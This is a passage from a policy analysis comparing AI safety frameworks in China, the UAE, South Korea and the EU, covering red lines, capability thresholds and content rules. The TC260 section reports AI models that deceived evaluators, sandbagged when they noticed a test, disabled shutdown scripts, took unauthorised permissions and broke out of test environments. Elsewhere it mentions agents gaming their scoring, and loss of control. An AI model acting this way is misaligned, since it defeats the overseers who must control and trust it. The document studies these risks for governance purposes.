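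To make that judgement, assessors look at three things together. The *deployment environment* is the setting in which a model runs, including its users, the systems it connects to, the rules that apply and the oversight available. The *threat source* is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as an attacker, a misaligned model or an operator's mistake. The *enabling capability* is the ability that makes the scenario possible when there are no extra safeguards.

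### A biological example

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a biological red line from version 1.0: "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A developer whose model gives good advice on laboratory work might want to know how close the model comes to this line.

The deployment environment depends on how people access the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it can do none of this for copies that people download.

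The most relevant threat source is probably someone who wants to make a pathogen but has little laboratory training, since barriers matter most to people who cannot already get past them. A state weapons programme would gain less from the same advice. Harm caused by a careless but well-meaning researcher would be an accident, which belongs to a different class.

The assessor then looks for the bottleneck, the ability that most directly determines whether the harm can happen. Troubleshooting is a good candidate, because novices can often find a written procedure but may not be able to tell why an experiment failed. The laboratory tests troubleshooting by asking models to find errors in biological procedures. It separately tests what models know about hazardous biology and whether they refuse to share it. The framework also recommends WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous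 knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills.

Depending on the three parts, the same model can fall into different zones. A model that is good at troubleshooting and that any novice can download would be a clear candidate for the yellow zone, but it might stay in the green zone if it ran on a company's servers with screening that works.

American biological thresholds already include the threat source, since they distinguish novices from expert teams. The Shanghai method also explicitly includes the deployment environment, and only Anthropic's sabotage threshold does something similar.

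The example also shows that the method leaves much to judgement. Multiple-choice scores show what a model knows, but not how much further a novice would get with its help, which is the uplift the American developers try to measure. The red line also doesn't specify how much a model must lower barriers to cross it, and even a good textbook lowers them a little. In July 2025 the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested, and said that it needed more detailed threat modelling before it could make stronger claims.

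### Versions 1.5 and 2.0

The laboratory's project page, AI45Lab, describes version 1.5, released in February 2026, as an incremental update with newer models and tests. The report for that version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas instead of seven, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. This was a change in what the laboratory tested that time and is not evidence that the researchers had stopped worrying about biological weapons.

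Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. Tse and colleagues list its red lines under five headings: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Self-replication and deception presumably come under loss of control. Collusion, the most distinctive hazard of 2025, is not on the list, so it seems to have neither a risk rating nor a red line.

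Concordia AI's own testing has a similar focus. Its monitoring platform, which tracks models from 15 developers around the world, began with cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. It did not initially cover persuasion, which is in the framework.

### Models that anyone can download

Many of China's leading models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and change them. For a yellow-zone model, version 2.0 relies mainly on checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use it. A developer can no longer do any of these once it publishes the weights.

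Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the companion document of November 2026 to deal with the hazards of releasing open-weight models. Its misuse section is mostly about developers losing control over a model after release. They cannot see what people do with it, attackers can remove its safeguards, and nobody can enforce labels on the text, images or video it produces. The document links unenforceable labels to disinformation, deepfakes and phishing. Its accident hazards include weakened safety training and flaws that spread from one popular model into many products. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for everyone at once, but the maker of an open-weight model depends on other developers to install the update.

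The companion document leaves out loss of control and systemic risk because, according to Tse and colleagues, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse. They say they will add both if such evidence appears. This reasoning is open to challenge. Google DeepMind secures its weights partly to stop a model from copying itself out. Publishing the weights removes that protection, and the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. There may be little evidence because few people have looked for it in models capable enough to pose these risks.

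The omission is also narrower than it looks, because the companion adopts version 2.0's red lines, including those on loss of control. Tse and colleagues also warn that a model could form a harmful intention in its hidden reasoning while its answers look compliant, and they ask developers to disclose whether they monitor the full reasoning or only the final output.

They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model behind a company's own interface, and that assessors should judge it by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after retraining, not by how it behaves at release. The least skilled users also matter, because they can download the unsafe version once a professional team has removed the safeguards and republished the model.

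The companion document also uses a fourth dimension, *societal resilience*, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Compulsory screening of DNA orders, for example, adds resilience because it makes a biological weapon harder to build even with a capable model. A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threat source and capability together create more risk than the society's resilience can absorb, so the same model might be acceptable in one country and not in another. This is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot restrict it to countries with enough resilience.

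A developer can release a model's weights in full only if the model is in the green zone and the risk is acceptable for modified versions as well as the original. In the yellow zone, the developer can release in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or host the model itself while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If assessors move a model to the red zone after its weights are out, the developer can no longer withdraw it, and any response has to come from hosting platforms and other companies.

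Tse and colleagues also scale the checks to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and one well below them needs only light measures. This makes sense if rival models already offer the same help, but the amount of testing then depends on what competitors have released, and a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Tse and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that small increases in risk can add up over many releases that each look acceptable.

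### The industry commitments

Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, have also signed a shared set of AI Safety Commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance coordinated the commitments in December 2024, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published them. An updated text followed in July 2025.

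The commitments are much less specific than a framework. In the clauses the Future of Life Institute quotes, signatories promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", run regular security tests of their infrastructure, and prioritize testing safety and reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance, education and law. These promises mostly concern whether a model works properly in ordinary use.

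Signatories promise to do more to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which is the closest any clause comes to a frontier hazard. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* treats this clause as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. That reading is generous, because the clause names no weapon, attack or level of ability. A company could keep the promise by testing for almost anything, so at most the clause mentions a group of hazards without committing anyone to a response.

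CAICT's priorities help to explain the emphasis, because a company that follows its lead would have good reason to work on legal compliance first. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised a CAICT report on AI safety from November 2025. CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss CBRN weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them in earlier remarks. CAICT also observed that Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

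### Which companies have frameworks

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reported that its reviewers had found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The July 2026 edition of the index, which covers evidence up to 3 June, reports the same for all three and for the French company Mistral. The index lists the industry commitments beside the Chinese companies' names, but only for reference, and one reviewer called such commitments "generic".

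| Company | Own framework | Other relevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None found by June 2026 | Industry commitments; co-wrote the open-weight framework of November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None found by June 2026 | Industry commitments |
| Alibaba | None found by June 2026 | Industry commitments |

Z.ai has become harder to classify since then, because three of its staff contributed to the open-weight framework, which is the nearest thing to a frontier safety framework from a Chinese company. But the framework gives recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not promise in it to test its own models against the red lines or to withhold a model that crosses one.

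The institute does not grade Tencent, MiniMax or Moonshot. METR's December 2025 list includes no Chinese developers, and its index lists MiniMax as not yet having published a framework. Neither the list nor the index shows whether Tencent or Moonshot published one during 2026.

### What a missing framework shows

A company can take a hazard seriously without having published a policy on it. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then access widened, and the weights came last. This staged release is very close to what the open-weight framework recommends for the yellow zone, and Z.ai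 did it three months before the framework was published.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Tse and colleagues consider this kind of filtering one of the most durable protections for an open-weight model, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned, but Kimi K3.1 Pro retained most of its hacking ability.

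There are smaller signs of safety work at other companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with having dedicated safety staff and being more open than its Chinese peers about misaligned behaviour in its models. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from exploiting flaws in how developers score them.

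Without a framework, outsiders have no way to predict or check a company's decisions. Z.ai had not said in advance what level of hacking ability would make it delay a release, so nobody could tell whether GLM-5.3 had reached it or whether the next model will be treated the same way. Z.ai could drop its precautions for that model without breaking any public promise. OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra was safe to release, but people could compare its decision with a threshold it had published more than a year earlier.

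The institute's reviewers also think that the grades of Chinese companies largely reflect the country's regulatory environment. They criticise the companies for deferring to government guidance, which they call "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. A Chinese company might reply that it has less need for a voluntary policy because the state already sets binding rules, but this argument holds only for the hazards those rules cover. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filtering are some evidence that the companies pay attention to cyber offence, but they don't show how either company would handle a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

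## The hazards in the Emirati and Korean frameworks

G42's framework looks much like a short American policy, with thresholds for biological weapons and cyber offence. Naver has moved away from that approach. Its 2024 framework covered loss of control and misuse, but its second version, from July 2026, doesn't mention loss of control or any weapon. Samsung's framework mostly covers the quality and safety of its models' outputs.

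In the table, "under study" includes hazards that a developer already tests for without having set a threshold.

| Hazard | G42 | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold | Mention only | Absent | Absent |
| Chemical weapons | Mention only | Mention only | Absent | Absent |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Mention only | Absent | Absent | Absent |
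| Cyber offence | Threshold | Mention only | Absent | Absent |
| AI research automation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Mention only, as autonomy | Under study | Absent | Absent |
| Autonomous replication | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmful manipulation | Mention only | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Content and social-stability harms | Mention only | Under study | Under study | Under study |

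### G42's two thresholds

G42 wrote its framework with METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. METR also shaped the American policies, so their similarity to G42's framework is weak evidence that an Emirati company working alone would have chosen the same hazards.

According to the passages METR quotes, a model reaches the biological threshold if it can enable "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. It also reaches the threshold if it can help someone design a new biological weapon with substantially greater potential for damage.

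The novice in G42's framework knows less than the one in Anthropic's, who might have an undergraduate science degree. A model that helped biology graduates but not beginners make a weapon could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without crossing G42's. G42's wording also gives no baseline for measuring uplift, such as the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses.

The route through new weapons matters most for biological design tools, AI models that design proteins, genetic sequences and other biological material. These tools mainly help people who already have some expertise, so a test with novices could miss the danger. Among the passages on biological weapons that METR collected from frontier frameworks, only G42's mentions design tools. G42 does not yet have a test for them, but it acknowledges that there is less research on evaluating them and says it is critical to develop measures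 over time.

G42's cyber threshold covers a model that automates powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. OpenAI's High threshold for automating whole operations requires reasonably well-defended targets. G42's broader range of targets is sensible because an attacker can do a lot of damage to a poorly defended hospital or water plant. But G42 does not define "powerful" or "critical", which leaves it a lot of room to decide whether a model qualifies.

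### How a G42 model reaches a threshold

G42 first tests its model on public and in-house benchmarks. It presumes the model is below the threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that is definitively below the threshold. Otherwise, G42 runs more detailed tests if the first ones cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

This saves work for a company whose models trail the best ones, but it depends on someone else having tested a stronger model and found it to be below a comparable threshold. Such models are getting harder to find for cyber offence, now that OpenAI rates its recent models High or Critical. G42 would have to compare its models with a weaker one, so a strong G42 model would pass less easily.

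G42 also says it may test models built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, in that language. This could matter for both hazards, because a model whose refusal training was mainly in English may refuse dangerous requests less reliably in Arabic.

G42 has four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security. It must restrict a model's release if it cannot achieve the deployment level the model needs, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the security level. Once a model reaches a threshold, G42 must also define a more advanced threshold with stronger safeguards. The framework therefore began with only the first threshold for each hazard, whereas OpenAI defined its High and Critical levels in advance.

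### What G42 leaves out

G42 has no threshold for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, but its safeguards cover all three. At the second deployment level, even a determined person should not be able to reliably get advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same level covers misinformation campaigns, fraud material and illicit text, images and video, so G42 includes some content harms that most American frameworks leave out.

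These safeguards might never apply to a model that was very good at chemistry but poor at biology and hacking. Such a model would reach neither of the thresholds that G42 ties its safeguards to, so nothing would clearly require the second level. G42's public leaderboard does score models on chemistry, as well as biology and cybersecurity, according to Fast Company Middle East.

The hazards that METR attributes to G42's framework do not include AI research automation or autonomous replication. G42's safeguards are designed for human adversaries who try to trick a model into helping them or steal its weights. The safeguards would do little about a model that caused harm without human direction.

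G42 has been inconsistent about autonomy. The framework's initial list has only the two thresholds, neither for autonomy, and G42's online summary calls autonomous operation and advanced manipulation "potential future additions". But G42's press release of February 2025 claimed that the framework also had thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", and the company repeated this in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that October. The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) also listed autonomous operations in specialised fields among the subjects of G42's risk analysis.

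The framework's own list is the best guide because the framework sets the rules. A revision could explain the October claim, but METR still quoted only two thresholds in December 2025, and G42's download page listed no later version in May 2026. Autonomy and manipulation are therefore best classed as "mention only".

G42 deals with many other harms through its general policy on responsible AI, which covers discrimination, misinformation, privacy and psychological harm. Anthropic divides its policies in much the same way.

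### Naver's 2024 framework

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) divides the potential harms of AI into loss of control and misuse.

Naver's framework defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their thresholds at earlier steps, such as sabotage or getting around oversight. Naver's definition describes the catastrophe itself, so it gives evaluators little guidance on what to look for in a model today.

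Naver aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, and it suggested computing power as an indicator of performance. At any plausible steady pace, the three-month review would come first, because a developer whose models improved sixfold every quarter would improve them almost 1,300-fold in a year (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296). The sixfold rule would matter mainly when performance jumped suddenly from one model to the next. It could miss a jump that came from better training methods, because these can improve a model without much more computing power.

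Anthropic once had a similar rule. METR notes that under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements would prompt a full assessment. Anthropic then compared the model with described levels of ability, but Naver had no such levels. Naver said it would look for "signs of alarm" without saying what they were, so it could review a model on time and still have no clear way to find a problem.

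Naver sorted AI into hyperscale, frontier and future systems, but set a review cycle only for frontier systems. It left the cycle for future systems undecided until their capabilities became clearer. A system that could disempower humanity would more likely belong to the future group, so the gravest hazard in the framework had no review schedule yet.

Naver defined misuse as developing hazardous biochemical weapons with AI or otherwise using a system "against their original purpose". The second part of this definition could cover almost any abuse, from fraud to cheating on an exam. Naver gave no examples other than biochemical weapons and did not say how much help a model would have to give before it became dangerous.

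To manage misuse, Naver asked whether a system had a general or a special purpose and how much it needed safety guardrails. The four combinations led to four decisions:

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

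Naver's matrix is stricter than its brief hazard list might suggest, because it requires the company to withhold some systems entirely. But Naver wrote that such cases might exist "in theory", which suggests it expected few.

Much of Naver's practical work at the time concerned content. It used Korean datasets on sensitive questions and social bias to build its guardrails, and it held a public challenge in which participants tried to make models produce harmful answers on subjects including disinformation, discrimination, illegal content and cyberattacks. The framework had no separate heading for cyberattacks, so they count as mention only.

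### Nine cells in place of two classes

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) starts from three groups that Naver wants to protect: users, members of society and the AI service ecosystem. Naver pairs each group with three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination), which gives nine combinations.

Each cell names only a group and a value. Some cells are easy to illustrate. Bad medical advice would threaten a user's life and physical safety, a large scam would threaten the economic value of members of society, and a shopping agent that treated some customers worse without good reason would unjustly discriminate against users. It is much harder to say what would threaten the life and physical safety of the AI service ecosystem, and Naver gives no example.

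The nine cells would presumably cover a weapon built with a model's help, under the life and physical safety of members of society. But an evaluator working from them would have no particular reason to test for this hazard, because Naver's document names no chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons.

It is less clear whether version 2.0 of Naver's framework covers loss of control. Naver says that this version builds on the misuse risks in the 2024 framework, which it now calls a beta, but does not mention loss of control, the earlier framework's other class of risk. The closest passage is about AI agents that reason and act within limits their users set. Naver expects such agents to bring new risks and plans to define them as they arise.

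Naver may not have stopped its loss-of-control reviews. It has reissued the 2024 document with the original date but also with the name of its AI Safety Center, which it founded in March 2026. The passages on review and deployment that METR quoted in 2025 are unchanged. Naver has not explained how the old document relates to the new one.

Version 2.0 of Naver's framework applies to services instead of single models, because Naver's products now combine several models, including other companies'. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver had already used the accompanying review process on AI Tab, a new AI service. Reviewing a whole service can find dangers that a test of one model would miss, such as a safe model passing a bad answer to an agent that acts on it.

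The new matrix first separates a special domain from a general one. The special domain consists of uses that Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, counts as high-impact. If such a service could have a high impact on the groups and values, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps evaluating it after that. If the likely impact is low, Naver sets suitable safety measures in advance.

In the general domain, Naver looks mainly at how widely people will use the service. A widely used service needs suitable measures before launch. Naver also sets measures before launching a narrow, low-impact service, but then relies on dealing with problems afterward.

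No cell in version 2.0 requires Naver to withhold a service. Naver could still withhold one, since it checks each service against safety standards and its board makes the final decisions. The 2024 matrix stated when Naver should withhold a system, but version 2.0 leaves this to standards that it does not set out.

### A dangerous chemical under both matrices

Both matrices sort products rather than individual requests. If someone asks Naver's search assistant how to make a toxic chemical that could kill many people, the request therefore matters only if it reveals a danger in the assistant.

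Under Naver's 2024 framework, the assistant is general-purpose, and biochemical weapons are an example of a special use that Naver must restrict. If tests showed that the assistant could give useful help with such weapons, it would have a high need for guardrails, and Naver would have to withhold it until safeguards that block this ability had proved effective. If the assistant knew too little chemistry to help, Naver could release and monitor it.

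Under version 2.0, the assistant would probably fall in the general domain and have a broad scope, because tens of millions of people might use it. Naver would therefore set safety measures before launch. These might well include training the assistant to refuse, so a user could see the same refusal under either framework.

In 2024, however, Naver had to find out whether the assistant could help, because the decision depended on that. In 2026, an assistant that could help and one that could not would both count as broad services, and both would get measures "suited to the service context". Evaluators could consider the extra danger when they estimate impact, but Naver gives them no scale for doing so.

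The change is larger for a specialist product. Suppose Naver built a tool for a few laboratories that work with toxic compounds, and the tool could also help someone make a weapon.

| Product | 2024 decision | 2026 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search assistant that can help | Withhold until safeguards work | Set safety measures before launch |
| Search assistant that cannot help | Release and monitor | Set safety measures before launch |
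| Laboratory tool that can help | Do not deploy | Set safety measures before launch; if Naver judges the impact low, rely on fixing problems afterwards |

The laboratory tool would go from the strictest treatment to possibly the lightest, because few people would use it. The number of users is a reasonable guide to the harm from biased or inaccurate answers, which grows with the audience, but a poor guide to the harm from weapons, which one capable user can cause.

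Version 2.0 covers accidents better than the 2024 misuse matrix, which was not designed for them. For example, if the assistant wrongly told someone that two cleaning products were safe to mix, the person could be badly hurt without anyone having misused anything. The new framework covers this case under users' life and physical safety, and Naver says it evaluates outputs for inaccuracy as well as harm. Such errors are probably far more common in a search service than attempts to make a weapon, but the worst case is much less severe.

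### Samsung and other developers

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on phones and other consumer devices. The company tests its models for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability. Its security staff also simulate attacks on the models, which does not test whether a model could help someone attack others. For each model, Samsung chooses which threats to test. The framework has no fixed list of severe hazards and no capability thresholds, and it does not mention weapons or loss of control.

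The list on Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, is slightly wider. It includes "dangerous information" and misuse of what a model generates. Samsung does not explain the term "dangerous information", which would cover instructions for making a weapon but also many other things.

The framework's narrow scope partly reflects Samsung's products, since a model small enough to run on a phone is less likely to give expert help with a weapon. It may also reflect which pledge Samsung was trying to meet. Samsung presents the framework as fulfilling the Seoul AI Business Pledge, not the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it also signed. Those commitments require companies to define intolerable risks, which the framework does not do.

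METR's list of twelve companies leaves out Samsung, though a footnote mentions that Samsung has published a similar document. The list also leaves out LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Kakao and Upstage in South Korea; the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi; and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Their absence is only weak evidence that they have published nothing on these hazards, because the list dates from December 2025 and, as Samsung's case shows, excludes some documents that companies call safety frameworks.

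## The hazards that laws and official frameworks name

China's binding AI rules mostly govern the content a model may generate. Its official warnings about weapons and loss of control appear in a voluntary framework. California has a law that covers catastrophes but not content. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers must always assess four named severe risks and should also consider content harms. South Korea's law lists sensitive uses of AI more than hazards, and the UAE seems to have no law on frontier hazards.

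In the table, "named" means only that the text mentions the hazard. What developers then have to do varies a lot.

| Hazard | China's AI Safety Governance Framework | China's generative AI rules | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named, with missiles | Not named | Named | Named |
| Cyber offence | Named | Not named | Named | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
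| Autonomous replication | Named, under loss of control | Not named | Named, under loss of control | Not named |
| AI research automation | Named, as self-improvement | Not named | Named, under loss of control | Not named |
| Loss of control | Named | Not named | Named | Named |
| Harmful manipulation | Named, partly as emotional dependence | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Content and social-stability harms | Named | 31 listed risks | For developers to consider | Not named |

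### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 2.0 of this framework in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Neither version is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a benchmark regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but thought China would turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

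Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that TC260 sorts them by origin: inherent risks come from flaws in models and data, application risks from how people use AI, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. The list includes both invented facts and biological weapons because TC260 doesn't sort by severity. It grades risks separately, by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An American threshold depends mainly on how intelligent the system is.

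#### Weapons

Version 2.0 has an entry on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This is a misuse hazard because it concerns losing control of knowledge about weapons, which can happen even if the AI system follows instructions perfectly. A researcher who searched the document for "loss of control" could easily misclassify the entry.

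Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes TC260's reasoning that extremists could use AI to learn how to design, make and use these weapons, because developers train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge of them and some systems can also retrieve documents. Among other measures, TC260 recommends keeping sensitive material on weapons out of the training data.

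The large American developers' frameworks have no heading for missiles, but they give much more detail on how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous. TC260's passage doesn't distinguish a novice from a team of specialists or give a baseline for measuring uplift, so a developer could not use it to decide whether a particular model was safe to release.

Other Chinese official texts discuss weapons less. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the country's arms control white paper mentions the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but no other way that AI could contribute to CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The newsletter also reported that a new standard on responding to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly.

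#### Loss of control

In version 2.0, TC260 said it could not rule out a sudden leap in intelligence that leads AI to compete with humanity for control. It described systems "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating, developing self-awareness and seeking external power". Self-awareness is a more unusual hazard to include than self-replication, and goes well beyond the situational awareness in Google DeepMind's threshold. TC260 recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and in an appendix on trustworthy AI it asked developers to leave the final decision to humans.

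TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete. Its entry on unexpected model behaviour describes models that break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or performed worse on purpose once they noticed a test. It also mentions models that escaped their test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the break-ins closely match what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

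TC260 lists these behaviours among the inherent risks, in the same group as false outputs. It treats AI escaping human control as a derivative risk, alongside effects on society and the environment. It therefore splits what American developers call loss of control into a present technical fault and a possible future outcome. That seems sensible, since a developer can test for the fault today without settling how likely the outcome is.

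The preface to version 3.0 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people might be unable to foresee or control the pace and direction of progress. This is the closest TC260 comes to covering AI research automation, but it gives no measure of speed like Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's fivefold increase.

#### Cyberattacks, agents and robots

TC260 describes three cyber hazards in version 3.0. The first is that AI lets people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. The second is that defences based on fixed rules fall behind attacks that adapt. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task forms its own intention to attack and then does so. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also cover the third hazard.

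Version 3.0 lists separate groups of risks for AI agents and robots. An agent might use stolen credentials, misunderstand its goal, call a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on a corrupted memory. A robot might misread its surroundings and injure someone, and faults could spread through a fleet of robots or vehicles. Few frontier frameworks cover physical accidents like these. Many such accidents would be local and reversible, and an ordinary product-safety regulator could deal with them.

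#### Work, attachment and the social order

Version 2.0 warns that AI may reduce demand for traditional labour, use up electricity, land and water, and upset conventional views on "employment, childbirth, and education". Meta's four tests exclude these gradual harms from its framework. TC260 is writing for a whole government, which has to deal with unemployment even when it arrives gradually, while Meta's framework only has to help one company decide about a model.

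TC260's entry on human-like interaction covers people becoming emotionally dependent on an AI product that then shapes their behaviour. This hazard overlaps with harmful manipulation but does not require any intent to persuade. A companion app that made millions of users slightly more isolated would fit TC260's description but probably would not meet Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, which is limited to high-stakes settings.

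In version 3.0, TC260 lists the risk that "individual countries" will use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. This is more a threat to AI development than a danger from AI. The American frameworks list no similar risk, and the United States is the main country restricting China's access to advanced chips.

### China's lists of forbidden content

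The binding rules are older and narrower. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they do not cover the dangers that Anthropic expects to appear first inside AI companies. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* distinguishes the measures, which govern these services directly, from the standards that give practical detail.

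The main standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. An appendix lists 31 risks in five classes, which follow the five clauses of Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The standard therefore mostly adds detail to subjects the government had already chosen.

| Class | Number of risks | What it includes |
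|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright and other intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition |
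| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable content in fields such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure |

The first class contains the political content. It opens with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system; harm to national security, interests or image; and incitement to separatism or damage to national unity and social stability. Its last entry covers anything else that Chinese law prohibits, so the list can grow without a new standard.

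None of the 31 entries mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or using a model for hacking. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as endangering other people's health, or as content that another law prohibits. But a developer could meet every numerical requirement in the appendices without asking its model any questions about weapons.

#### How the standard weights its risks

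The standard's reference method sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two classes and 20 for each of the other 14. The two groups therefore need at least 850 and 280 questions, which leaves 870 for the developer to assign. Three quarters of the questions that the method assigns concern political and other prohibited content or discrimination.

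Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from this bank, and the model passes if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks. A model could therefore give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate answers, which usually do little harm individually, but it would be a very poor limit for help with a weapon, because a single answer could do serious harm.

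A second test requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, national image, history and "heroic martyrs". Developers therefore have to train their models to discuss politics acceptably rather than avoid it. This takes much finer control over what a model says than a simple ban would.

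Developers also have to check their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5% of the material sampled from it contains illegal or unhealthy information, which the standard defines by the first four classes.

It is uncertain how strictly the authorities apply these rules. The standard is formally recommended, although it supports the filing process for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, considered it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

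Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI all helped draft the standard, which sets detailed national requirements for content. Alibaba and DeepSeek have no known frontier framework of their own. A comparison of frontier frameworks alone would miss most of what these companies have put in writing about safety.

China has not added binding rules on frontier hazards to its general cybersecurity law either. A recent revision added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

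### The EU's four risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that follow its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks:

- *CBRN*: a model makes attacks or accidents with these weapons and materials easier or more damaging.
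- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: a model enables the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The code describes loss of control broadly, with possible sources that include deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and models that create or improve other AI systems. AI research automation therefore has no separate heading, and a developer would assess it under the code only as a possible source of loss of control.

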